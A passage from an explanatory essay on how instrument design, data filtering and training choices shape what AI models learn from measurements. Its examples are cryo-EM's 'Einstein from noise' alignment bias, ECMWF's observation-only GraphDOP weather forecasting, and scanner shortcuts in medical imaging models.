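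Anderson was right that a system can predict well without containing an explanation a person would recognise, as many AI systems have since shown. But he was wrong to assume that the data arrive unfiltered. In *What Good is a Theory?*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2008) replied with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. By his figures, it would produce 10 petabytes of data per second and store about 15 petabytes a year, equal to a second and a half of output. A system called the *trigger* selects within moments which collisions to keep, and physicists design it around what they think might be interesting. A model trained on everything the collider has ever stored could not learn about a particle that the trigger always discarded.

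The trigger is one of several places where people's ideas enter:

| Stage | What people decide | How it can mislead a model |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument design | Which physical effect to detect, and over what range | A camera for visible light records nothing about a heat leak |
| Triggers and filters | Which events to keep | The model never sees an event of an unexpected kind |
| Units and coordinates | The scale and where zero lies | The same data can give a good or a bad score |
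| Data format | The grid, the sampling rate and how to mark a gap | A missing reading stored as zero looks like a measured zero |
| Architecture | Which patterns the network learns easily | A network that treats all parts of an image alike may miss a fault in one corner |
| Loss | Which errors training penalises, and how much | The model gets the average right and ignores the pattern |

The choice of coordinates can affect how accurate a model appears to be. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (Roy, Tripura and colleagues, 2026) compares a new model for problems in energy and radiation engineering with others. One rival predicted how fluid moves in a closed cavity with an error of 59.21%. When the researchers corrected only the convention for scaling positions before they reached that model, leaving its learned weights unchanged, the error fell to 2.195%. On a second problem,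 the stress in a permanently deformed material, it fell from 19.27% to 1.083%. Someone who saw only the uncorrected error on the first problem would have thought that the rival had learned almost nothing about fluids.

The choice of loss can matter as much. Suppose the temperature in a cooling channel varies between 299 and 301 kelvin, and a model predicts 300 everywhere. Its relative error is at most about 0.3%, though it misses the entire pattern. In Celsius the same field runs from about 26 to 28, and the same prediction has a relative error of up to about 4%. Roy and colleagues found this problem in their own tests. In one case, two models' errors over the whole field differed 37-fold, but their errors in the spatial pattern differed by at most a factor of 2.1.

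A system that chooses its own experiments needs further assumptions. Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes, searched only for hypotheses that linked a gene to a class of enzyme. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, explain that this restriction helped Adam work without people, since its equipment could test every hypothesis. It also meant that Adam couldn't discover anything that required a different form of hypothesis. Other autonomous laboratories start from a list of candidates that theory supplies, as the A-Lab in Berkeley did with compounds.

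Any experimenter also has to assume that most details don't matter. Gower and colleagues give the example of glass flasks of the same brand, model and age, which a designer may treat as interchangeable. A robot can record which flask it used, so someone can check the assumption afterwards, which is an advantage over a human's notebook. But it will record only what its designers equipped it to record. When several theories fit the data, the robot also needs a way to choose between them. Kuhn listed the qualities that scientists look for in a theory, including accuracy, simplicity and consistency with other theories, and thought that honest scientists could weigh them differently. A machine's designers do this weighing in advance when they choose its loss function and its penalty for complexity.

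Most of these decisions are harmless, for the reason Kosso gave. The scaling of a coordinate has nothing to do with which theory of fluids is true, and if the scaling is wrong, the model usually does badly and someone notices. The dangerous choices are those that push the result towards the answer people expect, because the model then appears to do well.

### How to get Einstein from noise

Cryo-electron microscopy is a clear example. Biologists freeze copies of a molecule in a thin layer of ice and photograph them with electrons. Strong doses of electrons destroy the molecules, so the doses are low and the images are very noisy. *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis* (Sorzano, Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues, 2022) reports that the signal in each image is between a tenth and a hundredth as strong as the noise. Software therefore averages many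 thousands of images. Since each molecule lies at an unknown position and angle, the software must first align every image to a reference picture.

In 2009 Maxim Shatsky and colleagues aligned 1,000 images of pure noise to a photograph of Albert Einstein and averaged them. The average was a recognisable portrait of Einstein. An interview with the structural biologist Helen Saibil, *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, reprints the picture.

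The procedure has three steps:

1. Slide the portrait across a noise image and, at each position, calculate a score for how well they match. The score is the sum of the products of corresponding pixels.
2. Keep the position with the highest score and shift the noise image so that it lines up with the portrait there.
3. Do the same for every image and average the results.

A two-pixel image shows why this works. Suppose the portrait is bright on the left and dark on the right, written (+1, −1). Each noise image is a pair of random numbers (a, b) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The software can leave the pair alone, which scores a − b, or swap it, which scores b − a, so it always puts the larger number on the left. The larger number averages 0.56 and the smaller −0.56, so the average image approaches (0.56, −0.56), which is the portrait with less contrast. Without the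 alignment step, it would have approached (0, 0).

More images make the false portrait clearer. The typical random error in each pixel of the average falls from 0.08 after 100 images to 0.008 after 10,000, but the 0.56 remains. The 0.56 behaves like the bias b in the algebra for a single instrument, except that it can arise even with a perfect instrument, because the software creates it by choosing each shift based on the noise.

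A larger picture gives more positions to choose from. Take a portrait of 100 by 100 pixels, which can lie in 10,000 positions, and suppose for simplicity that the scores at different positions are independent. The scale of the portrait is such that a score from pure noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single score then averages zero, but the highest of 10,000 averages about 3.85. That is tiny compared with the noise in one image, whose total size is about 100 on the same scale. Averaging shrinks the noise and leaves the 3.85 alone:

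| Noise images averaged | Size of portrait | Size of remaining noise | Correlation with portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 3.85 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 3.85 | 3.2 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1 | 0.97 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect copy. A real photograph is smoother than this idealised one, so its scores at neighbouring positions are similar and the effect is somewhat weaker. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a *phase*, which fixes where its crests fall. The phases largely determine the edges and outlines. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) proves in general that, for ordinary random noise, the average's phases converge on the portrait's, with a squared error inversely proportional to the number of images. The strengths of the waves need not converge, so the result looks like Einstein without being an exact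 copy.

A weak real signal in the data does not fix the procedure. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, studied a similar problem in which software rotates sets of points to match a template. Under the conditions they considered, a weak signal changes the average only roughly in proportion to the square of the signal's strength. Halving a weak signal therefore cuts its influence to about a quarter, while the template's influence stays the same.

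Biologists disagreed about this in 2013, after a group published a structure of a protein complex on the surface of HIV with detail down to about 0.6 nanometres. Richard Henderson, who later shared a Nobel Prize for developing cryo-EM, argued in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy* (2013) that the images might contain only noise, which the software had fitted to the group's reference.

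### What splitting the data can and cannot catch

The usual protection is to randomly split the images into two halves and process them separately. *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* (Heymann, 2015) describes how the software starts each half from a very blurred reference, then uses that half's own average from each round as the reference for the next. In each round, the software also compares the two three-dimensional maps using the *Fourier shell correlation*, which measures their agreement separately for coarse and fine detail.

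False detail can still grow in each half, because noise that survives one average by chance becomes part of the next reference. But the two halves contain different noise, so their false detail differs. In the 10,000-pixel example, two unrelated patterns would have a typical correlation of about 0.01. Detail that belongs to the molecule appears in both maps. The blurred reference can supply only coarse features, so agreement in fine detail has to come from the images.

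All this depends on keeping the two halves of the data separate. If the software aligned both halves to the same sharp portrait of Einstein, both would produce Einstein and agree very closely. Biologists were slow to adopt the safeguards. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, attribute this to the lower resolution figures that the safeguards tend to produce.

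Even a proper split of the data cannot detect a bias that both halves share. Sorzano and colleagues call the procedure "neither necessary nor sufficient", because the two halves may start from the same wrong reference or include the same wrong particles. An error shared by both maps raises their correlation. They recommend processing the same images with several different algorithms, though they accept that these could also share an error.

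Experiments in *Structure from Noise* (Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory, 2025) show how this can happen before any alignment begins. A microscope image contains many molecules, and software first has to find them, a step called *particle picking*. One method keeps the patches that resemble a template. Another uses a neural network, such as the widely used program Topaz, that has learned from examples what a particle looks like. The team generated images of pure noise, split them into independent halves and picked 100,000 patches from each. The maps built from the two halves had almost nothing in common when the patches were picked at random, but agreed well when they were picked with the template or Topaz.

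They then retrained Topaz on one molecule and gave it noisy simulated images of another. The patches it picked produced a map with features of the molecule it was trained on. The map's correlation with the true structure was 0.08, compared with 0.24 for a network trained on the molecule in the images. The retrained network had learned a template from its examples without being given one, and a learned template is harder to inspect than an image such as the photograph of Einstein.

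A better check is to see how much detail the procedure can produce from pure noise. Heymann aligned real images to a finished map, then aligned the same number of noise images to the same map. For two well-studied structures, a protein from the keyhole limpet and the shell of a virus that infects bacteria, the real images gave much more detailed maps than the noise did. He then tried the disputed HIV images, 124,478 of which were public. Except in very small samples, they did no better than noise. They did no better when he swapped dark and light in the map. When he barred the software from using detail finer than 2 nanometres in the alignment, the resulting map had detail only down to 1.8 nanometres, compared with the 0.6 that the group had reported.

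## Can AI forecast the weather from raw observations alone?

Weather forecasting is the most thorough test so far of AI that learns directly from instruments. Meteorologists have archived decades of readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations, and they can check every forecast against new readings within hours. Since 2024, researchers at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, have been training AI models on such readings instead of a physical model's output. In summer, these models' forecasts are now about as accurate as a leading physical model's for the first day or so. After that, the physical model is more accurate for the air high above the ground.

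### From scattered readings to a starting state

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how the air in each cell will move, warm or cool. It needs a starting value for every cell, but most cells contain no instrument. Forecasters fill the gaps with *data assimilation*, which combines the latest observations with the model's own forecast from a few hours earlier.

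Suppose the earlier forecast for a town was 10 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer there reads 13 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C. Data assimilation weights each value by one over the square of its error, so the thermometer counts four times as much as the forecast. The combined estimate is (1 × 10 + 4 × 13) ÷ 5 = 12.4 °C, with a typical error of 0.9 °C, which is smaller than the error of either source alone.

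Satellite readings take more work, because satellites measure radiation from a deep layer of air rather than the air's temperature. Meteorologists express this radiation as a *brightness temperature*, the temperature at which an ideal emitter would give off the same amount. Software calculates what the satellite would have measured if the forecast were right, compares this with the actual reading, and adjusts the forecast's temperature and humidity to narrow the gap. ECMWF's version looks for the starting state from which a 12-hour run of the physical model would best match all the observations in that period, without straying too far from the earlier forecast. Each time, it uses more than 20 million observations to fill a grid with 137 levels and cells about 9 km wide, according to *GraphDOP* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024).

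The resulting map of the atmosphere is an *analysis*. A *reanalysis* applies one version of the procedure to decades of old observations to produce a complete history of the weather. Most AI weather models learn from ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, and need an analysis to start each forecast. These AI models now rival the best physical models. But where instruments are scarce, ERA5 consists largely of what a physical model calculated, so an AI trained on it also learns that model's theory.

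### How do forecasters correct a satellite's bias?

The physical model also helps to correct the satellites. Call a satellite's bias b, as before, and the model's bias m. If the true value is x, the satellite reads x + b on average and the model predicts x + m. The average gap between them is b − m, and subtracting it from the satellite's reading leaves

x + b − (b − m) = x + m

Correcting a satellite's readings to match a weather model replaces the satellite's bias with the model's. If the satellite reads 1 kelvin too warm and the model runs 0.4 kelvin too cold, the gap between them is 1.4 kelvin, and subtracting it leaves the satellite's readings 0.4 kelvin too cold.

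Forecasters limit this problem with *anchor* measurements, which they trust enough not to correct. These include weather balloons and *radio occultation*, in which a receiver in orbit measures how much the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. Radio occultation depends mainly on accurate clocks. In the example, enough anchors would make the analysis 0.4 kelvin warmer, and the average gap would shrink towards the satellite's true bias of 1 kelvin.

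ECMWF's system, *variational bias correction*, estimates each bias at the same time as the weather. It represents the bias with a short formula, typically a constant plus terms for the viewing angle and the state of the air below, and finds the coefficients that make the satellite's measurements agree best with the other observations and the model. Where anchor observations are sparse, the estimate depends more on the model. The anchor observations can also be wrong, as weather balloon measurements were in the dispute over satellite temperature records.

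### What is GraphDOP?

McNally, Lessig and colleagues (2024), in *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations*, proposed leaving out both the physical model and the reanalysis. ECMWF's researchers had a practical reason to try this, because the ERA5 reanalysis uses less than 5% of the available observations, according to slides by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*. The slides also quote an estimate that better forecast models could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and better starting states by four or five.

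Other groups had replaced parts of the usual process with AI, but generally kept the reanalysis for training. For example, Allen, Markou and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, present Aardvark, a single network that goes from observations to forecasts. Its developers trained it on ERA5 first and refined it on observations afterwards. GraphDOP, the system that Alexe and colleagues built at ECMWF, never trains on ERA5's maps. Its forecasts take four steps:

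1. Collect 12 hours of readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations.
2. In the *encoder*, a small network for each instrument turns its readings into a common format and attaches them to the nearest of 40,320 points spread over the globe, about 111 km apart. Each point holds 1,024 numbers, which have no meaning assigned in advance.
3. In the *processor*, neighbouring points exchange information and the numbers move forward in time.
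4. In the *decoder*, software specifies an instrument, a place and a time. The network combines the three nearest points and outputs what that instrument would read there.

The forecast readings can then serve as input for the next 12-hour forecast, and so on for up to ten days. Because the decoder accepts any location, the team can predict what a balloon would measure even over the middle of the Pacific, where nobody launches one, and draw a full map from the predictions.

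Training penalises the squared difference between the predicted readings and the real ones from the following 12 hours, with weights that stop instruments with many readings from dominating. The first version was trained on data from 2004 to 2021. It was not given the laws of motion or the relationship between temperature and radiation, so it had to learn any such relationships from how they help to predict the next reading.

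### How accurate are its forecasts?

In the December 2024 paper, Alexe and colleagues compared GraphDOP with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physical model, over the winter of 2022–23. GraphDOP's one-day forecasts of the temperature two metres above the ground had 15% lower error than the IFS's. At three to five days, its forecasts were better than the IFS's in the tropics and worse in the northern hemisphere. They wrote that GraphDOP's forecasts several days ahead were not yet close to the best physical ones.

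The 15% overstates GraphDOP's advantage. GraphDOP started from observations about five hours more recent than those the IFS used. The IFS forecasts were also uncorrected, and Alexe and colleagues cite evidence that routine statistical corrections cut IFS error at ground stations by 10 to 15%. Each difference could explain part of the gap, and together they might explain most of it.

ECMWF gave newer scores in Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), *AI-DOP*. They come from June 2022, for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, and they compare both systems with measurements from stations and balloons:

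| Quantity | First day or so | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 m | GraphDOP's error starts at 1.8 K, the IFS's at 2.4 K | Equal by day 4 |
| Wind at 10 m | GraphDOP better | GraphDOP still better at day 10 |
| Temperature, wind and pressure patterns higher up | About equal for 24 to 36 hours | IFS better |

For this test, the IFS had the same resolution as GraphDOP's forecasts, which is coarser than the 9 km the IFS uses operationally. The month was also favourable, since Boucher and colleagues report higher errors in winter, which they attribute to less predictable weather and too few observations of winter conditions such as snow.

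By April 2026 a prototype was running daily and delivering forecasts ten minutes after the last observations arrived. According to the April slides, it is still weak in the upper air, particularly in the northern winter, and its errors grow faster than those of traditional systems. ECMWF has since developed a second observation-only system, AIFS-DOP, whose early results the slides call promising.

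The IFS is also no longer the strongest competitor. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* that AI models trained on reanalysis have already overtaken operational physical models, while global observation-only models have not. Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026) uses raw observations to sharpen a global forecast, so forecasters need not choose between reanalysis and raw observations.

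One reason for the gap may be a shortage of examples. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to turn observations into an ERA5-style analysis. The network memorised the large weather patterns of its training years and did worse on patterns of that size in a new year. Twenty years provide only about 7,300 daily examples of the state of the whole planet. Another reason may be that GraphDOP uses only the last 12 hours of observations, whereas data assimilation carries information forward from earlier ones through the physical model.

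Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of reference data, or a few extra hours of observations, can shift a system's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, so scores in this field need careful interpretation. They say traditional development takes about a decade to gain 24 hours.

### Which readings does it rely on?

Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) studied how a smaller version of GraphDOP, trained on fewer instruments, makes its forecasts in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*. Training a network involves calculating how a small change in each of its weights would alter its error. The same method can show how a small change in each input reading would alter a forecast.

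They applied this to a storm, the remains of Hurricane Martin, that hit Ireland on 8 November 2022. In the 24-hour forecast, the predicted pressure over Ireland depended most on satellite readings of water vapour just to the west, where the storm was when the forecast was made. In the 48-hour and 72-hour forecasts, it depended most on readings further west, around the low-pressure systems developing over the Atlantic. Meteorologists would look at the same areas. However, the team chose a single storm and described its interpretation as partly speculative.

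A second calculation estimated how much each reading reduced the forecast error. Forecasts of balloon measurements 12 hours ahead relied mainly on earlier balloon measurements of the same quantity at the same height. Forecasts 36 hours ahead relied more on satellites. The shift was clearest around Antarctica, where balloon stations are few. In one-day forecasts of air temperature about 1.5 km up, balloon readings of that temperature accounted for about 3% of the change in error, and one infrared satellite channel for 2%. In four-day forecasts, the balloons' share was about 0.5% and the satellite channel's was 3%.

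So the network combines the two sources sensibly, since a balloon measures one place, while the weather four days from now may come from across an ocean. A few channels made forecasts worse on average, including two microwave channels that mix signals from the ground and the air.

In *Learning from nature*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) tested what GraphDOP could infer without data from balloons or ground stations as input. They trained a version that received only infrared images from two weather satellites over the equator. It still placed a storm south of Iceland accurately, with about the right pressure at its centre, although infrared images do not measure pressure. On the far side of the Earth, which the satellites could not see, its forecasts faded to something like average weather.

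These results are good evidence for part of the proposal, that a network can learn how clouds, wind and pressure are related from readings alone, without inheriting a physical model's errors. But they do not show that the readings are accurate, because the readings used to score a forecast can have the same bias as those the network learned from.

### What happened to the instruments' errors?

Alexe and colleagues chose mostly *Level 1* satellite data as GraphDOP's inputs. These data are not strictly raw, because engineers have already calibrated and converted them from the detector's own units into quantities such as brightness temperature. A microwave sensor typically calibrates itself on every scan by viewing a warm target of known temperature and then cold space.

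A physical model also influenced the data. For some balloon, aircraft or ground measurements, the team removed gross outliers by comparing the readings with ERA5. This is harmless for a thermometer reading of 300 °C, but a stricter check could remove correct readings of weather that the model fails to reproduce, much as developers might have discarded the low ozone values that NASA's software flagged. The team prepared the satellite data both with and without variational bias correction to study the difference. A network trained on the corrected version would absorb the physical model's estimate of each satellite's error, even if it was never trained on reanalysis maps. Lean and colleagues later added winds inferred from cloud movement, which Alexe and colleagues had left out because the heights of those clouds usually come from a physical model.

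*OCELOT* (Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from the US weather agency NOAA that keeps observations more strictly separate from models. It screens its data without comparing them with a model, using the instruments' own quality flags and simple physical limits, such as the rule that the dew point cannot exceed the air temperature. But the prototype forecasts only 12 hours ahead and is less accurate than NOAA's physical model.

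GraphDOP has a separate encoder and decoder for each kind of instrument, so it can distinguish their readings. The decoder also receives the place, time, altitude, height of the sun and satellite's viewing angle where these apply. NOAA's prototype also receives an identifier for the satellite or other platform. A network can use this information to learn the offset between two satellites, but it can't learn which one is right, as with the ocean floats and probes.

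Slanted microwave readings come from higher, usually colder air, so they change by around 10 kelvin from the centre of the scan to the edge, which can be far larger than the differences due to weather. GraphDOP reproduces this effect closely, with a typical error of about 0.2 kelvin in one channel. When Lean and colleagues set the viewing angle to zero for every prediction, the effect disappeared and the differences between warm and cold air became visible. They could do this because the angle was one of the model's inputs. The same method would not remove a bias unrelated to any input, and Lean and colleagues leave open whether GraphDOP needs outside bias correction.

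The scores cannot settle that question. Compared with ground station readings, GraphDOP's five-day forecasts of ground temperature in the tropics were on average 0.1 kelvin too cold, while the IFS's were 0.9 kelvin too warm. But GraphDOP had trained on readings from the same kind of stations, so it would have learned any error they share and would still appear nearly unbiased. I doubt that this explains much of the difference, since the IFS has known errors near the ground, such as forecasting winter nights 0.5 to 1 kelvin too cold across much of Europe. Only a check against more accurate thermometers could show how much of the difference it explains.

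GraphDOP adds small biases of its own. Laloyaux and colleagues found that their version was a few tenths of a kelvin too cold over northern Canada. Changes in the instruments cause other problems. Boucher and colleagues list lost channels, new satellites and systematic errors among the issues their daily system still has to handle. Gupta and colleagues trained a network that receives the identity of the sensor and satellite. Its error rose by 5 to 10% for most quantities when some of its microwave sensors dropped out.

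### Two smaller systems

Zhao and colleagues describe ObsCast, a Microsoft system that forecasts the weather up to 18 hours ahead for the United States and Europe, on a grid of about 5 km. The researchers first hid readings from ground stations and trained a network to reconstruct them from nearby stations, satellite images and radar. The trained network then drew hourly maps of past weather, in effect a reanalysis made without a physical model, and a second network learned to forecast those maps.

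ObsCast forecast most conditions near the ground better than NOAA's detailed physics-based weather model of the United States, though not temperature more than 14 hours ahead. It also forecast rain better for the first four to eight hours. Its errors grew along the Canadian border because it had no forecast of the weather that would enter from the north. Some of the scores use ObsCast's own maps as the reference, which favours ObsCast, but comparisons with ground stations mostly give the same results.

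The researchers kept about 800 American stations out of training and tested ObsCast on them. Its maps' temperature error was 5.9% lower than that of NOAA's maps at these stations, compared with 11.2% lower at the stations used in training. This is a good test of whether ObsCast can fill in places it wasn't trained on, but a weaker test for instrument error, because the hidden stations resemble the others. If many stations stand near trees or buildings and record less wind than open ground would, ObsCast would learn to forecast the sheltered wind, and its forecasts would still match the hidden stations. Those forecasts would be right for somebody living beside one of the stations but too low for a wind farm on a bare hill.

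*GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (Kimpara, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The team, at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, trained two versions of one network to predict a weather satellite's infrared images ten minutes ahead, then repeated the step to forecast up to 12 hours ahead. One version received only earlier satellite images and fixed information such as terrain. The other also received wind, temperature and humidity from ERA5.

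The version with ERA5 had a lower average error at every lead time, by a small but statistically significant margin. The observation-only version's forecasts were too cold, which in an infrared image means too much high cloud. It grew large, round cloud masses that did not break up. The version with ERA5 had a similar fault, but its average bias seemed to level off. The observation-only version scored better for the highest clouds at longer lead times, perhaps because it tends to grow cold clouds more strongly.

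The network may have had a slight unfair advantage because it received ERA5 reanalysis fields for the hours it was forecasting, which a real forecaster would not have. The researchers expect that replacing these fields with a real forecast would make little difference. The satellite images used for training also came from an archive that NOAA had reprocessed to remove artifacts, while the test images had not been reprocessed. A difference like that can shift a measured bias by itself.

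Still, the team attributes the cloud errors to what the network was trained to predict, not to a faulty camera. Clouds barely change over ten minutes, so copying the last image with small shifts already gives an excellent prediction. Training therefore does little to teach the network what makes a cloud dissipate over several hours, and a perfect instrument would not have prevented this.

### Is a good forecaster also a good scientist?

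GraphDOP's forecasts contain at least one physical relationship that nobody gave it. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, because the Earth's rotation deflects moving air until the deflection balances the push from high pressure to low. Let u be the eastward wind, v the northward wind, Φ the height of a pressure surface multiplied by gravity, and f the strength of the deflection. The balance is then

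∂Φ/∂x = f v and ∂Φ/∂y = −f u

where x points east and y north. Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by −u, and adding them, gives

f = (v ∂Φ/∂x − u ∂Φ/∂y) ÷ (u² + v²)

In theory, the Coriolis parameter f equals twice the Earth's rotation rate times the sine of the latitude, or about 0.0001 per second at 45° north. In *Field campaign data in observation-driven AI weather prediction*, Lean, Alexe and colleagues calculated f from GraphDOP's forecasts and counted the result among the signs that the forecasts are physically consistent. This is impressive for a system that never received the equations. But the researchers already knew the formula and what to look for. GraphDOP outputs future readings, and it does not state that the Earth rotates or when the balance would fail.

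GraphDOP also cannot predict a quantity that no instrument in its training data measures directly. Alexe and colleagues give the example of sea-ice concentration. The model forecast the microwave signature of spreading ice well, but had no direct readings of concentration to learn from.

Slow trends are an even harder test. Suppose a satellite sensor drifts upwards by 0.01 kelvin a year. Over the 12 hours between the readings GraphDOP receives and those it predicts, the drift is about 0.00001 kelvin, which is too small to notice among forecast errors of around 1 kelvin. Over ten years it adds up to 0.1 kelvin, about half the warming per decade that the satellite temperature records were meant to measure. A network could forecast accurately throughout, and a trend calculated from its predictions could still be wrong.

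Forecasting is unusually well suited to learning from instruments because the model predicts future readings, which can be checked within hours. If GraphDOP puts a storm in the wrong place, readings from thousands of instruments soon show the mistake. But if a sensor has drifted for ten years, its next reading will have drifted too, so it will agree with the forecast and the comparison won't reveal the drift.

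## Do models trained on measurements learn the instrument as well as the world?

GraphDOP has to learn how its instruments behave, because its task is to predict their next readings. A system that diagnoses disease or classifies galaxies should ignore the instrument's effects, but it may learn to use them if they help it fit its training data.

Suppose a hospital photographs tissue samples with two scanners. Scanner A serves the cancer clinic, where 90% of samples contain cancer, and scanner B serves general surgery, where 10% do. Scanner A's images are slightly pinker. A model that answers "cancer" for every pinker image will be right 90% of the time, on its training images and on new images from the same two scanners. If the hospital then moves scanner A to a screening programme where 1% of samples contain cancer, the model will be right about 1% of those samples.

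This is *misgeneralization*, which means performing well on the training data by relying on a pattern, called a *shortcut*, that fails elsewhere. It can happen even if both scanners work properly, as long as their images differ and they are used on different patients. Collecting a million more images from the same two scanners would only make the shortcut easier to learn.

### Pneumonia or the hospital?

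*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The team scored its models by *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

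A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 needed no medical skill, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the X-rays and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, the probability that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH is 0.91 × 0.80, or about 0.73. The program ranks all of these pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and the program has to guess, which adds about 0.13. The total is about 0.86, and the program scored 0.861 when the team tried it.

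The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so the 0.931 had overstated how well it read X-rays, and it did not get worse at reading them in Indiana. Its Indiana score of 0.815 is uncertain because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there, and the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

The team then trained a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for all but 14 of 30,450 test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. A network also identified, without error, which department had taken a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai. The emergency department used machines from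 a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

The best evidence that the networks used these clues comes from an experiment in which the team changed only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each training group had 20,000 patients, half from each system, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%:

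| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored at home and the worse it scored elsewhere.

The X-ray machine was only one of the things that set Mount Sinai apart. Its patients were sicker, and the software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia there even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences. A model trained on X-rays can also still depend on human writing for the diagnoses it learns to predict.

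### Do newer models still recognise the scanner?

The choice of scanner can affect a model's accuracy even when it is unrelated to the diagnosis, because the model may learn what cells look like through that device. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested software that finds dividing cells in breast tumours, using 200 cases and four scanners. The software was scored from 0 to 1, based on the share of dividing cells it found and the share of its detections that were correct. Models averaged 0.683 when tested on the scanner they had trained on, and 0.325 when trained on a single different scanner.

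The size of the effect depends on the type of instrument. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that changing the scanner lowered performance in 11 of 14 radiology comparisons. The average loss was largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. The paper suggests that CT images depend less on a scanner's settings. CT values are also calibrated to a scale fixed by water and air.

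Developers now build many medical tools on *foundation models*, large networks trained on huge collections of images, mostly without diagnoses. A pathology foundation model takes a small square of a stained tissue slide and outputs an *encoding*, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Other developers then train small programs to predict a diagnosis from the encoding. Differences between laboratories can persist in the encodings even when the models train on many images from many places. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) describes encodings that cluster by medical centre. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that the models still had scanner bias when different machines scanned the same tissue.

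A benchmark called PathoROB measures the problem across 34 medical centres. For each tissue image, software finds the images with the most similar encodings. It counts those that show the same type of tissue but come from another centre, and those that come from the same centre but show a different type of tissue. The *robustness index* is the first count divided by the sum of the two. If 30 images match only in tissue and 10 match only in centre, the index is 0.75.

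*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports the index for seven foundation models and tests SPECTRA, a method for raising it. SPECTRA uses a public set of slides with 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, so every spot of tissue appears in 91 versions. Training rewards a model for encoding two versions of one spot similarly and different spots differently. All the candidates for a match come from a single combination of stain and scanner, so recognising the scanner doesn't help the model find the right one.

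| Model | Robustness index before | After SPECTRA | Finding the same spot on an unseen scanner, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 86% | 99.5% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 87% | 99.5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 94% | 99.7% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 85% | 99.1% |

Before the extra training, Phikon-v2's neighbours were more likely to match in centre alone than in tissue alone. The gains in the index are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the index to choose which version of each model to keep. Gains on independent tests were smaller. All seven models improved their average score on 38 cancer classification tasks, by 0.009 to 0.038.

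The same paper also describes a study in which Thiringer and colleagues scanned identical slides on different devices. The predicted probabilities shifted, but the AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients, hardly changed. Larger models were not reliably more robust. If one scanner raises every patient's predicted risk by five percentage points, the patients stay in the same order and the AUC stays the same, but a clinic that treats everyone above 50% will treat some patients it would otherwise have left untreated.

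*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that several foundation models performed well despite changes in stain and scanner, particularly when training included a few slides with varied staining.

### Can a model separate the galaxy from the telescope?

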